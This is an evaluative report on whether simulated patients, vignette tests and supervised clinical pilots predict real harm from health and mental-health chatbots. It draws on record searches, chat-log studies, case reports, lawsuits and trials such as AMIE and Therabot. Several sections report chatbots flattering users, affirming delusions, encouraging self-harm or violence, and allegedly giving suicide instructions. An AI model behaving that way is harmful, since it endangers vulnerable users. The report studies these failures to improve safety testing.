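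### Who can tell whether a simulated patient is realistic

Early simulated users in VERA-MH wrote several polished paragraphs at a time, thanked the chatbot profusely and sometimes described their own state of mind between asterisks. The developers noticed these faults and changed the instructions. Belli and colleagues warn against relying on clinicians' realism ratings to find subtler faults. Clinicians may compare the messages with what they know from talking therapy, but people are usually much more direct with chatbots. A simulated user who sounds like a therapy patient could therefore get a high realism rating and still be a poor imitation of a real chatbot user.

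Other studies check whether the simulated patient matches its own profile. For *TherapyGym* (2026), a person read 40 simulated conversations and picked the right profile out of ten every time. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) reports strong agreement between simulated patients and their profiles on 26 characteristics, and good realism ratings from nine people familiar with treating addiction. These checks show that the models follow instructions. They could also give high scores to simulated patients that disclose too much, since a patient who reveals everything in the profile is the easiest to match to it.

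Newer simulators are designed to make patients less predictable. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) used 516 published psychotherapy cases to train a model that first maps how a person's thoughts, emotions, behaviours and circumstances affect one another. For example, anxiety might lead to avoidance, and avoidance to more anxiety. Some of these links stay hidden unless the conversation triggers them.

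Thirty mental health professionals and trainees each interviewed SimAI and three older simulators for 15 minutes apiece. SimAI got the highest score for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, and one participant praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb". It scored lower than the best older simulator for staying in role (3.87 against 4.47), perhaps because less predictable patients seem less consistent.

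The participants were conducting therapist-style interviews, so the warning from Belli and colleagues applies here too. Li and colleagues acknowledge that seeming realistic to professionals doesn't prove that the model reproduces what drives real patients. They also used SimAI to test three chatbots in long conversations and found failures similar to those that experts had found by playing vulnerable users. That agreement is encouraging, but neither test involved real vulnerable users.

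### Looking real and predicting real failure rates

Even perfectly realistic conversations can produce the wrong failure rate if the mix of simulated users doesn't match the mix of real ones. SIM-VAIL divides its simulated users equally among six aims, including getting the chatbot to glorify their mania, which probably few real users want. Conversely, unrealistic simulated messages might happen to cause failures about as often as real ones do.

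The clearest evidence that one of these qualities can occur without the other comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators. The people and the simulators all dealt with the same AI agent. The researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty, measured the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers in each band, and averaged the gaps.

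With GPT-4o as the customer, the average gap was 9.6 percentage points, close to the 8.1 points between different groups of people. But GPT-4o's writing was very unlike a person's, scoring 31.5 out of 100 for communication style, compared with 87.4 for people. HumanLike-7B, one of the models trained to imitate users or sound human, had a gap of 22 points, the largest in the main comparison. UserLM, which matched real users most closely on most of RealSim's measures, had a gap of 14 points. That was larger than the gaps for most general models, although the margins of error overlap.

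Even when average results with simulated and real users are close, the kinds of errors can differ. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), another study of AI agents, the agents left out required information or included wrong information at a rate of 31.4% with simulated users and 12.2% to 23.6% with real users, depending on the group. Developers who relied on the simulation would have given this fault too much attention.

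Simulated users can also either overstate or understate an agent's success, so developers can't apply one standard correction to every simulator. Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers generally made the agent look more successful than it was with people. In *CUEing User Simulators* (2026), however, agents succeeded in 61% of tasks with people but 40% when an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B played the user.

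No published mental health study appears to have compared a chatbot's failure rate with simulated users to its failure rate with real users in similar distress. Bentley and colleagues say they do not yet know whether VERA-MH results generalise to real conversations or to what happens to users afterwards. The nearest evidence from health is the Oxford trial, where results with simulated patients only weakly predicted results with real people. The audit of Ash examined real conversations, but the test results reported alongside it came from scripted prompts.

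A company could run the missing study by using the VERA-MH judge, which can already score real transcripts, to score simulated and real conversations with the same version of its chatbot. It could then compare failure rates separately for each level of risk and openness. The company would need many conversations from users who had agreed to share them. If about 1% involved a risk, as in the random sample from Ash, it would have to screen about 20,000 to find 200 relevant ones, and probably far more for a general-purpose chatbot. Transcripts from documented cases of delusion are easier to collect but, like other incident reports, can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

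## Harm found in medical records, transcripts and incident reports

Researchers can also start with people who seem to have been harmed and review their past conversations with a chatbot. This can show whether scripted tests cover the situations that precede real injuries.

### Thirty-eight patients in Danish psychiatric notes

In a study announced in Aarhus University's *New research*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the notes of the public psychiatric service in the Central Denmark Region. Between September 2022 and June 2025, the service had contact with 53,974 patients, and its staff wrote about 10.7 million notes. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten alternative spellings of each, which they got by asking ChatGPT for likely errors.

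Only 181 notes, covering 126 patients, contained any of the terms. Two researchers read these notes independently, then discussed their disagreements. They concluded that the notes on 38 patients were compatible with harm from chatbot use. Delusions were the most common problem (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Mania came next, with fewer than five patients. The researchers withheld the exact number to protect privacy.

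Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives 0.07%, but the rate of harm among chatbot users can't be calculated because nobody knows how many of the patients used a chatbot. Some harmful cases may also be missing from the count, since staff did not routinely ask about chatbot use and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Gemini or Claude. If a third of the patients used chatbots and staff recorded one harmful case in ten, the rate among users would be about 2%, roughly 30 times as high. Both assumptions are invented, but they are consistent with the notes.

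The figure of 38 out of 126 isn't a usable rate either, because staff probably write down chatbot use more often when it worries them. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed good for their mental health, such as for companionship or to learn about their illness.

The researchers counted a case if chatbot use *potentially* contributed to a patient's symptoms. Their examples included delusions about the chatbot, using it for compulsive checking and asking it about suicide methods. The 38 patients could therefore include someone who asked about methods and got a refusal, and some may never have received a reply that a vignette study would score as unsafe.

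The notes also can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who is becoming manic sleeps less and may spend the night typing, so heavy use can be a symptom as well as a cause. Østergaard still argues, in a statement carried by Healthcare in Europe, that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with severe mental illness. His warning is defensible as a precaution, but the study shows only that the harm is plausible.

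### Delusions with and without a chatbot

*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* reports a second search of medical records, at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The search covered December 2022 to April 2026 and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis" and that 17 had neutral interactions with AI. The other 28 had delusions about AI but no documented conversations with it. Counting every patient with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI would have more than doubled the apparent number of cases.

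The raters also classified the chatbot's role in each case as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object of the delusion, four categories that the psychiatrist John Torous and two co-authors had proposed. Amplifier was the most common, in 18 of the 28 cases. Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a larger share than in the other two groups.

Most of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The researchers point to that model's sycophancy, but the period after its release was also longer, and far more people were using chatbots by then. Torous told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that what emergency departments and clinics are seeing "seems very different" from what the press describes.

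### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

Medical notes rarely include patients' conversations with chatbots. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed complete logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families did. Some answered a survey the researchers advertised, and others came through a support group, the Human Line Project. The researchers left out logs that showed no signs of delusion, so the finding that all 19 users had delusional conversations results from how they chose the sample.

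The logs contain 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but ten of the 19 users had at least one conversation with more than 1,000. The longest conversation had 5,067. The heaviest user and the chatbot exchanged 121,415 messages over 583 days, or about 200 a day. For comparison, a full conversation in the SIM-VAIL test has 20 messages.

The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as claiming that the chatbot was sentient. A language model then checked every message for each code. It labelled 37.5% of the chatbots' messages as giving grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and 21.2% as implying that the chatbot had feelings or consciousness. Most chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, though the paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and over 80% in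 another.

These percentages may be too high. In a check of 280 randomly chosen messages, each for one code, the language model had found the code in 49, while a majority of human raters found it in only 25. The sycophancy total includes reflective summaries, in which the chatbot restates what the user has written, and these are common in harmless conversations. Without logs from heavy users who came to no harm, nobody can tell which of these behaviours are unusual.

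Two researchers checked all of the most serious messages the model had flagged. They confirmed 69 in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases and encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. In 82 confirmed messages, users expressed violent thoughts about other people. The chatbots discouraged violence in only 17% of those cases. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33%, for how often they encouraged it. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

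Conversations continued more than twice as long, on average, after the user or chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already deeply involved may also be the ones who write them.

### Turning harmful conversations into a test

Most of the same team then used the logs to test newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 passages of about 19 messages each from 18 users' logs. As in deployment simulation, a newer model wrote the next reply, and an LLM judge checked it for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

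GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of the checks, compared with 86.2% for the original replies in the logs. Just over half of that difference does not represent progress, because GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, had a rate of only 50.3% when it answered the same messages again. Choosing passages in which the chatbot behaved badly exaggerates the improvement, as with OpenAI's hand-picked test cases. Comparing GPT-5.4 with the 50.3% rate is fairer and still shows a large improvement.

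Longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the passages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Passages with that much history come only from long conversations, which may differ from shorter ones in other ways. But another analysis accounted for how often the chatbot had already shown the same behaviour, and found that each extra 100 messages raised the rate of delusional behaviours by about four percentage points. A test that starts every case with no earlier messages would miss this effect.

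### Case reports and competing causes

Doctors' case reports describe one patient in detail and often include physical causes that a chat log leaves out. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. Her chat logs show that the chatbot encouraged the belief. She had also gone without sleep and was taking prescribed stimulants.

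*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) reports on a 13-year-old girl with delusions of grandeur and hallucinations. Her parents found thousands of chatbot messages from the previous three months, including replies suggesting that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever and had stopped sleeping, so her doctors looked for a physical illness. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* concludes that the chatbot was one of several contributing factors and not the main cause.

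*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes harm with a clearer physical cause, although the chatbot's role is no clearer. A 60-year-old man came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt with sodium bromide, which he had bought online after consulting ChatGPT. His blood contained 1,700 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He became paranoid, hallucinated and spent three weeks in hospital.

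The doctors who treated the man with bromide poisoning had no record of his conversation, so they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what chloride can be replaced with. Its reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but it gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Their test was in effect a vignette written after the injury, and it shows only that such a reply was possible. The man may have asked something different. The doctors suspect that he read about other uses of bromide, such as cleaning, in which case the information could have been accurate and still have led to the poisoning.

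### Who ends up in an incident database

The bromide report is also in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from press coverage, lawsuits and published papers. The number of entries doesn't measure how many people were injured, because some entries cover far more people than others. One concerns a single family's lawsuit over a death, while another covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thoughts or emotional dependence.

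A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the Danish records study itself as an incident. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026) describes it as a study of 54,000 patients and omits the 38, so a reader could easily assume the researchers studied 54,000 chatbot users.

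The Human Line Project collects cases from the people affected. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, founded it after a relative's breakdown. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the group had around 200 members in January 2026, including friends and relatives of the people affected. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* puts membership at about 400 and reports that the group vets applicants because defenders of AI had harassed its early meetings.

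People join such a group because they already blame a chatbot. Someone who is still deluded is unlikely to apply, and so is someone who had a breakdown but never connected it with the chatbot. Brisson told AFP, in an article carried by Daily Sabah, that most members had used ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT is also the most popular chatbot, this doesn't show that it is more dangerous than the others.

Lawyers also select cases. *‘Social media on steroids’* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) reports that hundreds of people who contacted one lawyer, Meetali Jain, blamed chatbots for suicides, delusions or dependency. Far fewer cases reach a court. Fortune (2025) describes seven filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and one teenager. Lawyers have good reason to choose clients with severe injuries and preserved transcripts, so lawsuits probably over-represent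 both.

American states have also sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, cites a scripted test in which about 45% of chatbots' answers about the news contained errors, and quotes false claims from a review of 47,000 real ChatGPT conversations. Neither the test nor the review measures injury.

At least eight more states sued OpenAI in October. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) lists allegations of dangerous medical advice, encouragement of paranoia and coaching in suicide. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. All the incidents may date from before August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers. The complaints are therefore weak evidence about the current product, although the states doubt that it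 is safer.

These sources also overlap, so one person could appear in a transcript study, a newspaper, an incident database and a lawsuit, and look like four separate pieces of evidence. Some of the 19 users in the transcript study had already appeared in prominent news stories. The Human Line Project supplied some of the study's logs and puts members in touch with lawyers, as The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025) reports.

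### Whether the tests or the injuries came first

If scripted tests predicted harm well, they should have revealed the main failures before people were injured. The table lists early examples of tests and injuries for three kinds of harm. Earlier ones may exist, so the table shows only the order of these examples.

| Harm | Injury or report | Scripted test | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Brisson's relative in hospital, March 2025 | Therapy scenarios, June 2025; 12-turn conversations, September 2025; single messages, March 2026 | Injury first |
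| Suicide | Sewell Setzer, 2024; Adam Raine, April 2025 | 30 single questions, October 2024; 60 prompts, 2025 | First test between the two deaths |
| Medication or diet | Bromide poisoning, published August 2025 | The doctors' own question to ChatGPT, same paper | Injury first |

In 2023, well before either the tests or the injuries, Østergaard suggested that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis, according to the review *The Parallel Consultation*. In June 2025, a study led by Moore found that chatbots encouraged delusional thinking in therapy-like settings. That month the New York Times reported on users whose conversations with chatbots had led them into delusions. Brisson launched his group the same year, while his relative was still in hospital, Patriquin reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI*.

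Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations* (2026) describes a test from March 2026, a year after Brisson's relative fell ill. Shen and colleagues gave three versions of ChatGPT 79 statements that suggested psychosis and 79 neutral ones. With the free version, clinicians' odds of rating a reply worse were 43 times as high when the statement suggested psychosis. The test found a weakness, but because it still used single messages, it couldn't show whether the chatbot would strengthen a belief over weeks.

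Suicide is the clearest case of a test that was done in time but measured the wrong thing. Setzer, who was 14, had become infatuated with a character on Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented personalities. In October 2024, after his death and six months before Raine's, McBain and colleagues put their 30 questions to other companies' models. The models did not directly answer the most dangerous questions, which looked reassuring.

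Morrin recounts that Raine, who was 16, had sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months. The chatbot allegedly eventually gave him instructions for a suicide method and offered to help with a note. A model can refuse a dangerous question at the start of a conversation and answer it months later in the same conversation, so the test result and the allegation can both be true.

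Developers already had reason to suspect that the length of a conversation mattered. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved strangely late in a long conversation with a journalist. Microsoft acknowledged that long sessions were more likely to go wrong and temporarily capped their length. In October 2025 OpenAI published results from suicide and self-harm conversations of up to 40 turns. The August version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable responses as the conversation grew longer, while the October version was more stable. This test did examine length, but OpenAI published the results six months after Raine died, and 40 turns is still a small fraction of his conversations.

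Testers checking dietary advice would probably not have thought to ask the question in the bromide case, because asking what can replace chloride looks like chemistry homework. They would probably have asked about crash diets or dangerous supplements, as the Center for Countering Digital Hate did with its eating disorder prompts. Some of the eating disorder cases in the Danish notes also involved ordinary-looking requests, for help with counting calories. Each answer could be accurate and suitable for most people, and the danger would depend on who was asking and how often.

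### What a transcript can't show about the person

Longer and better-chosen conversations would address some of these failures, but Morrin argues that text alone can't establish harm, because similar words can come from very different states of mind. For example, "I haven't slept, but I've finally cracked it" could come from a student finishing a thesis or from someone becoming manic. Alarming words aren't a reliable sign of danger either. In psychiatry, the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least, and some patients with very disordered thoughts pose no risk to anyone.

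The transcript study gives this argument some support. Two researchers checked the 133 messages that the language model had flagged as violent thoughts and rejected 51. The team also struggled to get the model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character, so the same sentence could have been part of a story early in that log and a delusion later.

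The argument applies mainly to slow deterioration, where it counts against audits of real conversations as much as against vignettes, because even a complete transcript may not show that a user has stopped sleeping. A reply that urges a suicidal person to act is unsafe whatever the person's state of mind, and a transcript is enough to show that. Morrin accepts that tests of single replies remain essential for such immediate dangers.

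Morrin therefore proposes measuring the person as well as the text. After a short conversation, participants would report how certain they feel about a belief, whether they would consider evidence against it, how agitated they are and how strongly they want to continue. Researchers would also ask about their sleep and behaviour afterwards. Clinicians would report suspected cases as they arise, and researchers would check health records linked to donated transcripts for hospital admissions, medication changes and self-harm.

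Psychiatrists at UCSF and researchers at Stanford plan to compare chat logs from people with mental illness to their medical histories and treatment records, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. If the logs have reliable dates, the researchers could check whether heavy use began before or after the symptoms, which neither the Danish notes nor the 19 users' logs could show.

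## Clinical pilots: from actors to real patients

In a clinical pilot, researchers recruit patients before they use the chatbot and then follow them, so they know how many people used it. Researchers who search medical records or chat logs instead find people after the harm has happened. Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) allows an unusually direct comparison between simulated and real use, because researchers tested it with actors and later with patients at a Boston clinic.

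### AMIE with actors

*Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested AMIE on 159 scripted cases from Canada, the UK and India. Trained actors played each patient in two text chats, one with AMIE and one with one of 20 primary care doctors, and didn't know which was which. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who reviewed the consultations rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26.

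The two measures on which specialists found no significant difference are among the most important for safety. They were whether the advice to seek more urgent care was appropriate and whether the consultation was free of invented statements.

Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the test was unlike ordinary practice. Doctors rarely take a history by text chat, so the format may have put them at a disadvantage. Only ten scenarios were designed to involve no worrying new diagnosis, although much of primary care is ruling out disease. In separate tests, AMIE did worse with simulated patients whose English was poor.

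### The Boston clinic study

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes AMIE's first use with real patients, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between April and November 2025. Patients who had booked an urgent appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with their doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

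Of the 114 patients who started the study conversation, 100 finished it and 98 of those also attended their appointment. The diagnostic results cover those 98. Twelve of the 14 who didn't finish had technical problems or didn't follow the study's rules. The other two turned out to want help with something other than the complaint they had booked for, one with a matter related to pregnancy and one with mental health, and had to stop because the study excluded both topics. Actors keep to the complaint in their script, so the earlier test couldn't have shown how often patients raise a different one.

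A doctor watched every chat live through screen sharing and had to stop it if there was an immediate risk of harm to anyone, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if the conversation could lead to clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. None of the doctors stopped a chat.

Supervisors stepped in three times without stopping the chat: once to ask about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care, and once to correct AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), written after the study appeared in a journal, reports that doctors corrected or added to up to six chats. Two of the three known remarks concerned emergencies, so counting only stops leaves out some of the most useful safety data.

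Three doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from medical records eight weeks after the appointment. It was on AMIE's list for 88 of the 98 patients (90%), among the first three suggestions for 73 and at the top for 55 (56%). These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the patients' own doctors had received its list before the visit. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so AMIE's suggestion would have looked right if the doctor had simply accepted it. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher in those cases, but the difference wasn't significant.

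### What carried over from the actors

| Measure | With actors | With clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | More accurate than doctors' | Similar in quality to doctors' |
| Treatment and test plans | Rated above doctors' | Similar in safety and appropriateness, less practical and less cost-effective |
| Clinicians' ratings of the conversation | Above doctors' | Very favourable, higher than with actors |
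| Patients' ratings of the conversation | Above doctors' on 25 of 26 measures | Mostly favourable, but lower than actors' ratings |
| Trust | Favourable | Fewer than half thought AMIE seemed honest or would keep their information confidential |
| Advice to seek urgent care | No significant difference from doctors | No emergencies to test it on |
| Invented statements | No significant difference from doctors | One that a supervisor corrected |

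The actor study correctly suggested that AMIE could take a good history and produce a useful list of diagnoses, but it did not predict patients' lack of trust. Actors don't share their own private medical information, so they may be poor judges of whether they would trust a chatbot with it.

AMIE outperformed doctors in the actor study but not in the clinic, and differences other than the patients may explain the change. The clinic doctors could examine people and read their records and AMIE's transcript, while doctors in the actor study had only a chat window. Google had also trained the earlier AMIE on medical conversations, whereas the clinic version was a general Gemini model with detailed instructions. To isolate the effect of real patients, researchers would have to test one version of AMIE with both actors and real patients, and compare it with doctors working under the same conditions.

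A later study with scripted patients, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, also did not predict the weakness in AMIE's plans. It covered several visits per patient and found no area in which doctors did better. In Boston, reviewers who didn't know who had written each plan found the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE proposed more tests because, without the patient's records or a physical examination, it had to consider more possibilities.

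The clinic study couldn't test for the weakness seen in the simulations, because it admitted only patients whose records listed English as their main language. Participants also needed a laptop or desktop computer, and they were younger than the clinic's urgent patients overall.

### No comparison group

Every patient in the study used AMIE, so the study can't show whether they fared better or worse than they would have without it. The study compared AMIE with doctors on the quality of diagnoses and plans. The researchers never showed AMIE's treatment plans to patients or their doctors, so the plans couldn't help or harm anyone.

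Google announced the study's publication in a post by Schaekermann (2026), *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The evidence for the title's claim is weak. In interviews, some doctors reported better-prepared patients and faster rapport, but the study did not compare these visits with similar ones without AMIE. Google's parent company also funded the study.

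### How many patients would be enough

By the rule of three, no stops in 98 patients is compatible with a true stop rate of up to about 3%. That figure combines two versions of AMIE. After 50 conversations, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow. Each version had no stops, but in only about 50 patients, so the upper bound for each is about 6%.

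To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, researchers would need a clean record over many more patients. The exact formula behind the rule gives:

(1 − 0.001)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

That is about 30 times the size of the Boston study. At the same pace, one clinic would need roughly 20 years to recruit that many participants.

All 2,995 conversations would also have to pass without a stop. A single stop would raise the number needed to about 4,740. If the true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, the chance of seeing no stops in 2,995 patients would be 22%. A trial of that size could therefore easily fail to show that a system meets the standard, even when it does.

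Measuring harm to patients would take far more people, since some come to harm whether or not they use a chatbot. Researchers would have to compare the harm rate without the chatbot, p₁, with the rate among its users, p₂. The approximate number needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If the chatbot doubled the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the trial would need about 23,500 patients per group.

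The Boston study puts no upper limit on how often AMIE would miss an emergency, because none of the participants turned out to need emergency care. Clinic staff had already screened out patients who needed it.

### Penda Health and the alerts that clinicians ignored

A pilot can be much larger when the tool advises clinicians instead of patients. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, studied AI Consult, a tool based on GPT-4o that checks what clinicians type into the patient's record. It shows green for no concern, yellow for advice and red for a serious problem that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

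Penda randomly gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The abstract reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with AI Consult made 13% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors, which is about one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits.

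The benefit to patients is less certain. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Fewer than 40% of patients answered the follow-up call. The company's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm, but such reports depend on staff noticing a problem and linking it to the visit.

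Before this rollout, Penda had tested the tool mostly by methods other than scored vignettes. Its staff audited 100 real cases from an earlier version and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough documentation to assess. They also tried to make the new version fail, and found that it gave too many red alerts about missing history and that acknowledging one alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing.

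In live use, the tool's replies slowed down when many clinicians used it at once, and often came too late to help. Testing had missed this problem, and Penda rewrote the software to bring the average response time below three seconds.

Clinicians also ignored many alerts. At first, 35% to 40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same as in the control group, where the tool ran unseen. Penda then coached clinicians and showed them how they compared with colleagues, and the share fell to 20%, while the control group's stayed at about 40%. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% lower in the main period.

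The audit of the earlier version, which examined real use, had already found many cases in which clinicians didn't act on correct advice. A vignette study that scored only the tool's advice would have missed both the delays and the ignored alerts, and would probably have overstated the tool's benefit.

### Therabot and patients with mental illness

The Boston study excluded people who sought help for their mental health, but the Therabot trial was designed for them. For *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder through advertisements on Meta's platforms. They randomly assigned participants to use Therabot, a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, or to join a waiting list.

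Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports that Therabot users' symptoms fell by an average of 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, and their eating-disorder concerns by 19%. These percentages include any improvement that would have happened without Therabot. Symptoms also fell more among Therabot users than among people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025). That comparison is better evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show how Therabot compares with a human therapist or another chatbot.

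Brodeur and colleagues note that staff monitored all of Therabot's replies and contacted patients after an inappropriate reply or an immediate safety concern. The trial therefore tested the chatbot and its human monitors together. According to Dartmouth, the trial's researchers warned that such systems can become dangerous to people in a crisis if no clinician oversees them.

The trial is also too small to rule out rare harm. Even if all 210 participants had used Therabot and none had been harmed, the upper bound on the rate of harm would be about 1.4%. No published scripted safety test of Therabot appears to have results that can be compared with the trial's, so we can't tell from the trial whether vignettes would have predicted the replies that staff had to correct.

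### How supervision limits what a pilot can show

Patients in the Boston study had three protections that someone using an ordinary chatbot at home lacks. Clinic staff would probably have sent the woman with the sore calf to an emergency department before she reached AMIE. If she had got through and AMIE had told her to rest, a doctor watching the screen could have told her to go to the emergency department at once. If the doctor had missed the danger too, she would still have had an appointment within five days.

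If nobody comes to harm in a supervised pilot, that is only weak evidence that the chatbot would be safe without supervision. Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to 5% of patients and supervisors correct nine out of ten of those errors. Only 0.5% of patients then leave with dangerous advice, and a pilot with 98 patients has a 61% chance that none of them do. Without supervision, that chance would be less than 1%.

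Researchers can recover some of this information by counting the errors that supervisors correct. The three remarks in Boston are better evidence about unsupervised use than the absence of stops, but they cover only the errors that supervisors noticed and chose to mention.

Supervision can also change what patients write. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that patients who know a doctor is watching may be less likely to challenge the chatbot with claims they found online. In tests, pressure from simulated users often made chatbots' replies less safe, so a pilot with polite, observed patients could miss those failures. Counting supervisors' corrections wouldn't reveal them, because the risky conversations wouldn't take place.

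Other studies with real patients also kept doctors involved. In *Conversational Medical AI* (2024), a doctor rated each reply from the health company Alan's chatbot within 15 minutes. UCSF's *AI shows promise in improving diagnostic and management quality* describes a review of 461 urgent care visits in Los Angeles in which an AI program assessed patients before they saw a doctor. Such studies remain scarce. Reiter found that most trials of harm from health chatbots used people pretending to be patients, and named the Boston study as an exception.

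Researchers could learn more about unsupervised use by reducing supervision in stages. Doctors might first watch every chat live, then review transcripts within minutes, and later check only a sample. At each stage, researchers would record how many errors reached patients and what the patients did next. Running a tool unseen in the background, as Penda did, is a safer way to start because researchers can compare its advice with real cases before anyone acts on it. But this can't show whether people would follow the advice, and in Nairobi much of the benefit was initially lost because people didn't follow it.

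## Which vignette designs carry over to real use

The tests in the earlier cases differ in many ways, so comparing two of them rarely shows which feature made the difference. The last column of the table refers to four kinds of prediction: whether a failure can occur, which of two systems is safer, whether a new version is better than the old one, and how often failures happen. "Untested" means nobody has compared the result with suitable field evidence.

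| Case | Source of scenarios | Answer format | Turns | User | System tested | Outcome scored | Field comparison | Predictions that held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American doctors (Peabody and colleagues) | Researchers | Open answers | Written case | None | Doctors | Guideline criteria met | Unannounced actors | Average rate, within about 5 points |
| Bihar practitioners (Mohanan and colleagues) | Researchers | Open answers | Interview | Interviewer with scripted answers | Practitioners | Treatment | Unannounced actors | Possible failures, but not rates (salts: 72.4% against 17.4%) |
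| ChatGPT Health (Ramaswamy and colleagues) | Clinicians | One of four letters | 1 | None | Full product | Urgency of advice | None | Untested (52% under-triage) |
| Psychiatric triage (Weilnhammer and colleagues) | Language model, checked by a psychiatrist | One of four letters | 1 | None | Models | Urgency of advice | None | Untested (5.5% under-triage) |
| Oxford trial (Bean and colleagues) | Doctors | Five options and a list of conditions | 1, or a chat | None, or simulated | Models | Course of action, conditions | Volunteers acting as patients | Not rates (conditions: 94.9% against under 34.5%) |
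| Ash (Stamatis and colleagues) | Researchers and campaigners | Free text | 1 or 2 | None | Model without its safety classifier | Direct or harmful replies | Audit of 20,000 conversations | Untested, because the audit measured a different failure |
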